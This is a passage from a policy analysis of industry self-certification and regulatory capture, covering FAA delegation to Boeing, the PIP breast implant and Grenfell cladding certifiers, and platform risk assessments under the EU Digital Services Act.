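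The history of the delegation rules bears more directly on capture. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on certification. The agency set up an advisory committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, and a Boeing employee who advised the company's own ODA unit, and it used the committee's recommendations in expanding the programme. Bahrami then worked for the aerospace industry's trade association before returning in 2017 to head aviation safety at the FAA. Industry thus sought wider delegation and got it. Under the tests described earlier, anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the policy departed from the public interest, which was hard to argue in 2012, when American airlines had hardly any fatal accidents.

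Concealment and a lack of capacity explain more about MCAS than capture does. Commercial pressure explains why so many of the omissions avoided cost and training.

After the Lion Air crash, an FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had reported but no breach of the rules. The inspector general found that both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. Even a perfect compliance audit might therefore have passed the aircraft. Nobody with full knowledge of MCAS had made an adequacy assessment of whether pilots could cope when it failed.

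### The repair and the 2020 law

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors, acted only once for each event and could not overpower the pilots. Airlines had to give crews simulator training. In its review of the changes, the FAA (2022) listed MCAS's original reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the stabiliser as the first three safety issues.

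Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator retests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They also found that FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review. Because the committee had a Republican chairman at the time, these findings make it harder to dismiss the House report as partisan.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the terms:

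- The FAA must approve each new member of a large manufacturer's unit and assign the unit's members FAA safety advisers.
- It may not delegate a safety assessment for an airliner until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react, except for routine tasks.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can act without a pilot's command.
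- A supervisor who interferes with a delegate's work commits an offence punishable by a civil penalty, and manufacturers' employees who report safety problems have legal protection against retaliation.

The disclosure duty and the check on human reactions address the two gaps that let MCAS through certification. The protection for delegates is harder to enforce, because an employer can disadvantage someone without giving an order.

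Congress soon relaxed another part of the act, which barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting crews to faults. The FAA had earlier accepted Boeing's argument that such a system was impractical and too expensive for the MAX. Boeing asked for relief because its two remaining MAX versions were going to miss the deadline, and Congress granted it in return for other safety improvements.

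The act also ordered an independent expert panel, which reported in February 2024. The panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the supervision of its delegates, which reduced the opportunities for interference, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate against them through salaries and layoff rankings. In the payoff model, the 2020 act had made it riskier to press a delegate, but the company still controlled *F*, the delegate's pay.

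Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 are still listed as open. One would require the FAA's training group, which agreed by email to leave MCAS out of the manual, to document its approvals formally.

### The door plug and the return of delegation

Besides approving a design, the FAA must issue an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft, confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had let Boeing's unit issue these certificates too, but took back that power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after finding production faults.

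On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the job. The aircraft was about two months old, so the FAA's own inspectors had issued its certificate, a task the agency had taken back from Boeing. This did not prevent the failure, because an inspector who examines a finished aircraft cannot see missing bolts behind the cabin wall.

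The FAA capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. Later that year the inspector general audited the agency's oversight of 737 and 787 production. *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, described weaknesses that limited the agency's ability to find and resolve production problems. In June 2025 the accident investigators blamed the missing bolts on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause.

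In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authorisation of Boeing's unit for three years. On 12 September it proposed fines of $3.1 million for hundreds of safety violations. In one case, the agency said, a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the delegate had found it did not meet the standards. Two weeks later the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with the agency's inspectors. In October it raised the limit on 737 MAX production to 42 a month.

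The FAA argued that returning some certification authority to Boeing would free inspectors to watch the aircraft being built, where they might have caught the missing bolts. The FAA could also use the alternating weeks as a test by comparing the defects that its inspectors and Boeing's delegates found on similar aircraft. This would be close to the independent re-measurement that exposed the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

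## Private certifiers of breast implants and building materials

Boeing's approvals came from its own staff, but makers of medical devices and building products often buy approval from outside certifiers that compete for their business. Two disasters show how this can fail. A French company sold breast implants filled with unapproved silicone, and a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in June 2017. French courts and a British public inquiry later examined what the certifiers had checked.

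### How the EU certifies medical devices

In the United States, the FDA itself approves the riskiest medical devices. In the EU, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, usually a private company. National governments authorise these bodies to check devices and notify the European Commission of them. The manufacturer pays the fee and can choose any notified body authorised for its type of product. Once it has the certificate, it can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

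Under the 1993 directive that then covered breast implants, the notified body usually assessed a high-risk device by examining a dossier on its design, including the materials, and auditing the manufacturer's quality system. This system consisted of the company's written procedures for designing, making and inspecting the product, and the notified body returned periodically to check whether the company followed them. It could also visit without warning and ask for tests, but the directive did not specify when it had to.

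### The PIP implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a breast implant manufacturer in the south of France, hired the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, which TÜV first approved in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design dossier, which specified a silicone gel made by the American company Nusil. TÜV approved the design on 15 March 2004. By then PIP had been using an unapproved gel for well over a year.

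*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, describes how the fraud worked. PIP began using a gel other than Nusil's in October 2002. Employees deleted purchases of this gel from the company's database and hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming. They did not falsify the records of Nusil purchases, which showed a sharp fall from 2002 and no purchases in 2004, when PIP made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain Nusil gel.

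According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV made 13 checks at PIP between October 1997 and January 2010 without recording a breach. In March 2010 the French medical safety agency inspected the factory and found the substitution. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud.

PIP had sold nearly a million implants since 2001. About 30,000 French women had them, and more than 18,000 have had them removed. According to Mediapart's *French court orders compensation for victims of faulty breast implants*, there could be up to 400,000 claimants worldwide. A 2012 British report found that PIP's implants ruptured twice as often as other makes, according to DW's *PIP breast implants*.

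TÜV argued that its job was to audit a quality system, not to test implants or search for fraud, and that PIP had deceived it too. It also argued that reported ruptures gave no warning, because PIP's rate was about average from 2002 to 2007 and rose only at the end of 2009. This makes the purchasing records more important, because they contained a clue that did not depend on patients being harmed first.

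### What a certifier must do

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts found that TÜV announced all eight of its visits between 1998 and 2008 in advance and never inspected business records or had the devices examined. Two courts rejected her claim, partly reasoning that certifiers do not work to protect patients.

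Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's highest court what the directive required. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt*, gave patients part of what they wanted:

- The purpose of a notified body's work is to protect the people who use the device.
- A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records.
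- If there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to do its job properly.
- National law decides whether patients can claim damages from a notified body that fails in these duties.

The court rejected the argument that checks were entirely optional, because a certifier that was free to ignore evidence of a faulty device could not perform its function. But a certifier has to investigate further only when it has a reason for suspicion, and one that examines little is less likely to find a reason. The ruling therefore gave certifiers little incentive to examine more than they had to.

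Schmitt lost her case in Germany later in 2017, since the evidence did not show that TÜV had had grounds for suspicion.

### The French litigation

French courts started from different facts. TÜV's auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps of a surveillance audit. They had inspected PIP's purchasing department repeatedly from November 2004. The Cour de cassation therefore did not need to decide whether TÜV should have sought out business records, because its auditors had already looked at some.

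TÜV objected that comparing gel purchases with implant production was a complicated accounting exercise, since PIP bought many materials, held stocks and made other products. This would be a good answer to a small discrepancy, but it is much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none of the approved gel and made 20,000 implants. The French judges held that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the unapproved gel because staff hid it only when they had notice. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have been enough.

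French courts needed a decade to settle this point.

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable to six distributors and about 1,700 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV must pay €60 million to more than 20,000 women |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling overturned |
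| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | TÜV liable, but about 6,200 claims fail for lack of evidence |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court | TÜV liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | TÜV's breach confirmed, some questions of damages reopened |
| January 2026 | Toulon commercial court | Final damages for 371 women |

Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reported that after the 2015 ruling, women who had received provisional payments of €3,000 each faced having to return them. The 2023 decision reopened part of the case because the Aix judges had contradicted themselves by making TÜV pay for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the first audit that should have caught it was in November 2004. The Cour de cassation sent that part to the appeal court in Lyon. In 2024 it confirmed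 in further cases that the certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

In January 2026 the Toulon court set final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, 341 of them British. The women's lawyer told the news agency EFE that the ruling was the first in a series expected over the following two years. Earlier payments had mostly been advances, pending medical assessments.

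TÜV is paying largely because PIP can't. In the payoff model introduced earlier, the rulings raise *L*, the certifier's cost of being caught, for every notified body that operates in France. But the payments come more than 20 years after the audit that should have found the fraud. The judges found that TÜV had been careless, but they did not establish that it had been lenient with PIP to keep a client.

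### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

In a non-binding recommendation in 2013, the European Commission advised notified bodies to make unannounced audits, for which it said there was no established practice. It also advised them to check whether purchases of critical raw materials matched the number of finished products, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 turned much of this into law. Notified bodies must audit makers of higher-risk devices at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they test samples. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier, but they may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and they must disclose any earlier refusal. These two rules limit the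 kind of shopping around that bond issuers did with credit ratings.

The regulation also made every notified body apply for authorisation again, under tougher requirements for staff and independence. Officials from other countries and the Commission help assess the applications. About 80 bodies had worked under the old directives, but only about 20 had the new authorisation when the regulation took effect in May 2021. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and received 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

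Because certifiers did not have time to examine every device, hospitals risked losing some that nobody had found unsafe. Small manufacturers and makers of devices for rare conditions were most at risk, since a new certificate costs about the same however few devices it covers. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. The number of notified bodies has since risen to about 50.

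The shortage may have made it less risky for certifiers to be strict, because a manufacturer that would wait years for a new certifier can't easily threaten to leave its current one. But the shortage also lets certifiers charge more, and a long queue gives them a reason to hurry.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the regulation by ending the fixed five-year validity of certificates, allowing more remote auditing and making audits less frequent. The proposals needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. A routine visit may add little when a manufacturer has a good record, but PIP also had a good record, with 13 checks and no recorded breach, and it could have deceived a remote auditor more easily than a visiting one. The proposals would do less harm if certifiers kept testing products bought on the open market, which the manufacturer cannot prepare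 for inspection.

### Certificates for Grenfell Tower's cladding

A refurbishment completed in 2016 covered Grenfell Tower, a 1970s block of council flats, in panels made of two thin aluminium sheets with a polyethylene core, which fuelled the fire a year later. The manufacturer, Arconic, had marketed the panels in Britain with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier that manufacturers pay. British law did not require such a certificate, but the certificate gave builders independent assurance. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, called certificates like it "a powerful marketing tool".

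Fabricators can rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into trays, called cassettes, which hang from rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both versions for Arconic. The cassette burned so fiercely that the laboratory stopped the test early, while the riveted panel did far better. In January 2008 the BBA, which had not seen the cassette result, issued a certificate that gave the panels a favourable British fire rating. In April 2014 Arconic sent a copy of the certificate to the cladding contractor to support the panels' use on Grenfell, where the builders fitted cassettes.

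The inquiry found that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger. Arconic denied misleading any certifier or customer, but its internal emails weaken this denial. In July 2006 its British sales representative told senior colleagues that the company had supplied certificates for other products to see whether that would keep customers happy.

The British Board of Agrément (BBA) was therefore a victim of concealment, as TÜV was. But the inquiry also blamed the BBA's incompetence and what it called an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers. The BBA's contract let it demand strict compliance from manufacturers, but it did not do so. The inquiry attributed this to a conflict between winning customers and being rigorous on behalf of the people who rely on certificates. In its opening statement to the inquiry, the BBA said it was committed to helping improve construction safety.

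The insulation maker Kingspan obtained a BBA certificate in 2008, although it had changed the product since the fire test it relied on. It then approached Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building control departments and issued its own certificates. In 2009 LABC approved the insulation, falsely stating that it could count as a material of limited combustibility. A Kingspan manager joked to colleagues that they had sent LABC's officer so much fire data that they had probably blocked his server. Kwak's earlier point about interest groups flooding agencies with information also applies to this certifier.

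The inquiry concluded that LABC had failed for years to take basic steps to make its certificates accurate. LABC (2024) replied that the inquiry's conclusions "entirely coincide with our own", following its internal investigations. Kingspan has acknowledged serious past failings but points out that the inquiry did not find that these failings caused the fire. Only a small amount of its insulation was on the tower.

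### The test house that advised the government

Certifiers rely on laboratories, and the most respected fire laboratory in Britain was the Building Research Establishment (BRE). After its privatisation in 1997, BRE continued to advise the government on fire safety while selling tests to manufacturers.

One of those tests involves building a section of wall more than eight metres high and lighting a fire at its base. The result applies only to the exact combination of materials tested. Celotex, which made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, failed the test in early 2014. For a second attempt that May, it added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, so the insulation appeared to have passed without them. Celotex used the result to sell the insulation for tall buildings, and LABC relied on the report to issue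 a certificate.

The inquiry found BRE complicit in Celotex's strategy. It described poor practice in BRE's testing of external walls from 1991 onwards, so privatisation can't fully explain the poor practice. In some cases the inquiry saw a wish to accommodate existing customers and protect BRE's standing at the expense of its integrity and public safety.

Tests done for the government could also go unpublished. In 2001 BRE tested polyethylene-core panels for the government, and they burned violently. The government did not publish the results or tighten its guidance. If BRE had been free to publish every test, for both private and public clients, builders would have known about the panels long before 2014.

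### Competing building control

Building control checks that construction work meets the regulations. Since the mid-1980s, developers in England have been able to hire a private inspector instead of using the local council. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that inspectors' interest in winning and keeping clients conflicts with their duty to the public, and that competition creates a similar conflict for councils.

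The clearest example is the National House Building Council (NHBC), the largest private provider. It knew that builders were using combustible insulation in high-rise walls, against official guidance. The inquiry found that the NHBC was unwilling to upset its customers and the wider industry by revealing how common this was.

At Grenfell, however, the council that owned the tower, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, checked the work through its own building control department. The inquiry found that the department's surveyor did not scrutinise the design properly. This failure is closer to a lack of capacity than to a commercial conflict of interest, and taking the work away from private inspectors would not by itself have corrected it.

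### Who checked the certifiers

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) charges fees to the certifiers and laboratories it assesses. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024), by BMTA, a trade body for testing laboratories, summarises the inquiry's criticisms of UKAS. The inquiry found that UKAS was too lenient with the BBA, relied heavily on organisations to report their own weaknesses, and did not follow its own policy of watching a live test at BRE every four years. It also found that long-standing flaws in UKAS's assessments persisted after the fire.

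There were many checks, but nearly all relied on documents that the manufacturers chose to supply. TÜV audited PIP's procedures and never analysed an implant. The BBA read test reports, and UKAS examined how the BBA handled them. Cutting open an implant or burning a cassette would have revealed the problem, as re-measuring chimney emissions did in Gujarat.

The British certifiers and TÜV had the same incentive to keep customers, but only the British record shows that it affected their work. The inquiry had the internal records of the BBA, BRE and NHBC, and found commercial motives at all three. The French courts had to decide only whether TÜV had met its duties, and carelessness was enough to show that it had not.

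### Reforms after Grenfell

In 2018, the government banned combustible materials in the external walls of new residential buildings above 18 metres. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, a new Building Safety Regulator took over building control for high-rise homes, so developers can no longer choose who inspects those buildings. Inspectors of other buildings must now register with the regulator and show that they are competent, but private firms still compete for that work.

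The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would test and certify products itself and publish the test results with each certificate. Manufacturers would have to hand over a product's full testing history, a requirement that would have covered the 2004 cassette test. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post-privatisation failings* described the proposal as, in effect, replacing private certification with state certification.

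The UK government's formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), accepted the single regulator but not its role as certifier. It argued that a regulator that also issued certificates would have a new conflict of interest because it would be policing its own decisions. This objection is reasonable, but it does not rule out a separate public certifier. The government's decision also leaves manufacturers paying the certifiers they choose, so the reform depends on how well the new regulator supervises those certifiers.

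The government also appointed a panel under Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had reviewed building safety after the fire, to consider whether people with a commercial interest should carry out building control. In December 2025 the government published plans for the single regulator. As a first step, in January 2026 it moved the Building Safety Regulator from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, to a separate body.

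Britain has had a problem similar to the EU's certifier shortage. Developers need the Building Safety Regulator's approval before they start work on a high-rise block, and in 2025 many waited several times longer than the 12-week target for new buildings. Some delays came from poor applications and some from a lack of specialist staff. Developers could not switch to a faster inspector because the reform was designed to prevent that.

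## Large platforms' assessments of their own systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires the largest online platforms to assess the harms they may cause, such as harm to elections or to teenagers' health. There is no laboratory test for these harms, as there is for how a cladding panel burns. The DSA calls them systemic risks, a term that in banking means the risk that the financial system fails.

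### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The duty applies to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They include social networks such as Facebook and TikTok, marketplaces such as AliExpress, and pornography sites. Article 34 requires each company to assess the risks that come from the design of its service or from the way people use it, in four areas:

- the spread of illegal content;
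- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing, including gender-based violence.

The company must assess its systemic risks at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It has to consider its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising systems, among other things. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks. It lists examples, such as changing the design of the service, but the company chooses which measures to take.

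Neither article defines civic discourse, sets a scale for measuring risk or states how much risk is acceptable. The legal scholar Martin Husovec has said that the law in effect tells companies to do something about risks to "everything we cherish". Companies therefore assess their own risks against standards they largely set themselves.

Each company must have a compliance department that is independent of the operating business. Its head reports directly to top management, can warn it about systemic risks, and cannot be dismissed without its approval. An outside auditor paid by the company reviews the work every year. The European Commission supervises the process and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

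Companies generally send their assessments to the Commission in August and publish them in November, and they may remove confidential passages from the public version. The first assessments, from 2023, became public only in late 2024.

### How the design could invite capture

Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar, argues in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* that this design tends to favour the companies. A risk is always a threat to some interest or goal, so whoever defines the risks also decides which interests count. The companies make that choice first, and regulators, researchers and campaigners then respond to it, relying on data that the companies produce.

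Even sincere assessments can be distorted, because companies built their systems for measuring and managing risk mainly to protect the business. Staff can most easily see the harms that already cost the company money. According to news stories reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which are based on internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, the company in 2022 classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem of bad user experience. It told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and big brands, because they might upset public figures and advertisers.

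Griffin adds that treating a political dispute as a risk to manage makes it look like a technical problem. Attention then goes to small adjustments, such as a new reporting button, and away from the business model. The officials, academics, campaigners and company experts who discuss these adjustments meet repeatedly at the same conferences, and Kwak thought this kind of contact could lead to cultural capture. Companies can also give money or access to the groups whose views suit them.

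Legal endogeneity, introduced earlier, could also shift the law towards the companies' own practices. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how judges in American employment law came to treat employers' grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies as evidence of fair treatment without looking closely at whether they worked. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found something similar in privacy law, where policies, assessments and training records can stand in for real protection of people's data.

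Through the DSA's codes of conduct, platforms could influence how their own risk mitigation is judged. They help to draft these codes under the Commission's supervision, and the codes then guide what counts as adequate mitigation. A voluntary code on disinformation became an official DSA code in February 2025.

Politicians, journalists and researchers also have the power to define risk. They have come to treat disinformation as a leading systemic risk, although neither article mentions it and scientists still dispute how common it is and how much it changes people's views. When war broke out in Gaza in 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil-society groups objected that this encouraged platforms to suppress politically unwelcome speech. This concern is also a reason to leave companies some discretion,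 because if officials defined harm to civic discourse precisely, they would be deciding which lawful speech to discourage.

### How the duty can work against companies

Griffin also explains how outsiders can use the duty against a company. Michael Power distinguishes the risks an organisation is supposed to manage from the risk to the organisation itself if others judge its management inadequate. The DSA lets campaigners and researchers turn the first kind into the second, so a danger to users can also expose the company to a large fine.

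If a platform's written assessment names a risk every year and the company does little about it, a regulator can quote the assessment. If the assessment leaves out a harm that staff had measured, internal documents can show the omission. Like a bank that understates the risk of its loans, a platform gains by reporting less risk, because it then has less to do. But a bank has to state a probability that supervisors can eventually compare with defaults, while a platform may describe its risk only with a word such as "medium".

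If this reply is right, the assessments should improve over time and regulators should be willing to contradict them, whereas capture would leave the assessments vague and lead regulators to adopt the companies' categories.

### Three years of reports

Civil-society groups found little improvement in the early reports. *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes in the Risk Assessment and Mitigation Measures* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025) found that Meta's first reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical and relied heavily on the company's own policies, although the law requires an assessment specific to each service. *From First to Second Iteration*, a comparison by the European campaign groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in the reports that platforms published in November 2025.

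ECNL (2026), which works on the law affecting civil society, examined how TikTok dealt with fundamental rights in its third systemic risk assessment. TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium" but gave no substantive information about how it reached that rating, so readers could not check it.

WHAT TO FIX's *DSA Risk Assessments* reports that no social media company had disclosed any risk from its monetisation services, which let people earn money from what they post. These payments can reward illegal or false content. The group reviewed seven platforms' third-year reports in *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* and still found the assessment of these risks inadequate.

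A company can also redefine a risk. In early 2025 Meta relaxed its rules to allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and trans people. In its next assessment it renamed the category "hate speech" as "hateful conduct" to match its own rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*. Meta said it had assessed the change beforehand and adopted "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations", the wording of Article 35.

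The campaign groups want stricter regulation, and some of them judged the reports against their own idea of what a good assessment should contain. Comparing the reports with the companies' internal documents is a firmer test. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) did this for Meta's and TikTok's European assessments, using documents that had emerged from American lawsuits. It found the assessments largely descriptive and reported significant gaps between the companies' public claims and the evidence of how they dealt with the risks, especially risks to minors.

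The regulators' first overview of systemic risks gives some support to the theory of legal endogeneity. The law requires the European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, to publish an overview of the main systemic risks every year. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) argues that the first was largely a descriptive compilation. Such a compilation repeats the companies' choices about what to report. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published its second overview on 1 July 2026, with an introductory section on protecting minors.

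The reports of late 2026 suggest that regulators can influence the companies too. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added two risks that relate directly to European expectations: children under 13 using the service and criminals recruiting minors. But Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites.

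Companies remained free to decide how to assess other subjects. X is under investigation over sexual images that its chatbot Grok may have generated without people's consent. X acknowledged in its assessment that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as content made elsewhere. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", while its auditor concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

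The assessments have also become harder to compare from year to year. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram assessments into one report, cutting the page count by 45%, and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Bing, Pornhub, Shein and XVideos also changed their scoring. A company may have good reason to improve a crude scale, but unless it also rescores earlier years, outsiders cannot tell whether a lower score means less risk.

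### The request for X's assessment

In September 2023, a few weeks after the first assessments were due, someone asked the Commission for a copy of X's assessment. The Commission refused, relying on a general presumption of secrecy that EU courts have accepted for documents in certain other procedures. The applicant complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

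In the November 2025 *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* and later papers in the case, the European Ombudsman disagreed that risk assessments are as sensitive as those other documents. The Ombudsman also asked whether anyone monitored that platforms published their assessments on time, and whether the Commission checked that their redactions were lawful. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case in May with a finding of maladministration, more than two and a half years after the request. By then, X had published the report itself.

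The case doesn't show that X influenced the Commission, which may have wanted to protect its investigations. But the Commission treated the assessment as confidential by default, and this benefited X because outsiders can use an assessment against a company only if they can read it while it is still current.

### The findings against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission contradicted the companies' assessments at least five times in preliminary findings, which are formal accusations. The accused company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

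The first finding, in February, concerned TikTok's addictive design (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*). In April the Commission found that Meta had failed to identify and assess the risk of children under 13 using Facebook and Instagram, which its own terms forbid (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July the Commission turned to the addictive design of Meta's platforms. In November it found for a second time that TikTok had assessed risks inadequately, and on 3 December it issued the finding on Meta's scam advertisements.

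The July case shows how much an assessment can leave out. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta did not adequately assess how the design affects users' physical and mental wellbeing. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Instagram and Facebook’s addictive design breaches DSA* (2026), Meta had not considered features such as highly personalised recommendations, autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed that never ends). These features largely determine what users see and how long they stay. A compliance audit would confirm that Meta had delivered a yearly assessment, but only an adequacy assessment would reveal that the main features were missing from it.

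These findings weaken the stronger forms of the capture argument, because the Commission did not accept the companies' account of the law or of the risks. By Carpenter and Moss's tests, the record shows a conflict of interest within the companies but very little capture of the regulator. However, the Commission chose subjects that already had public attention, mainly children and fraud. It has left the companies' definitions largely in place on monetisation and civic discourse, where the campaign groups also found the assessments weak.

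### Meta's scam advertisements

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026), Meta had named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly assessments, and the risk stayed largely the same throughout. The Commission took this as evidence that the company had failed to learn from experience, and defenders of the duty to assess risks had this kind of use of the assessments in mind.

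It also found that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or likely the harm was, and had not examined some common tactics closely enough. One tactic used AI-generated or manipulated content in which a public figure appears to have grown rich from an investment. Users who clicked usually reached a fraudulent page that asked for their payment details.

The documents that Reuters described in November 2025 show how much Meta knew. The table compares some of them with Meta's assessments. The entries on detection and user reports come from Meta's August 2024 assessment. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, discusses that assessment.

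| Subject | Meta's assessments | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A named risk every year | About 15 billion showings a day of high-risk scam ads (December 2024) |
| Detection | Meta was investing in better automated models | Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud |
| User reports | A team reviewed reported content around the clock | Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week (2023) |

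Greek fact-checkers cited by EDMO noticed that Meta's assessment did not state how accurate the automated review was or what share of user reports a person examined. Readers would need those figures to judge the assessment's claims.

In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that high-risk scam advertisements alone brought in about $7 billion a year. Its staff noted that people who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more, because the system matches advertisements to a user's interests. Article 34 specifically requires companies to consider the effects of their advertising systems.

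Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive, because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. The estimates are global, so they don't show how large the problem was in the EU. But a regulator would have learned more from a rough estimate with its limits explained than from a bare statement that the risk existed.

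The internal documents also bear on whether Meta's measures were "effective", as Article 35 requires. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta also charged suspected scammers more if they fell below the 95% threshold. The company told Reuters that this reduced both scam reports and its revenue slightly, so the higher price may have deterred scammers.

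Meta made faster progress when it assigned a special team to its advertising from China. It calculated that scams and other banned content supplied about 19% of its advertising revenue from China in 2024, and the team cut the share to 9% in the second half of that year. Meta then paused the team's work and later disbanded it, and by the middle of 2025 the share was back to about 16%. Stone said the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

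In November 2024 Meta's staff made nearly the same calculation as in the payoff model introduced earlier. They noted that scam advertisements with higher legal risk earned $3.5 billion every six months, which almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to another document. The documents also state that Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone disputed that this was company policy. A plan from October 2024 focused on countries where Meta feared regulatory action soon. This evidence complicates both sides of the argument, because Meta treated the harm as a cost to manage but also responded to the threat of enforcement.

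### Meta's reply and outside measurements

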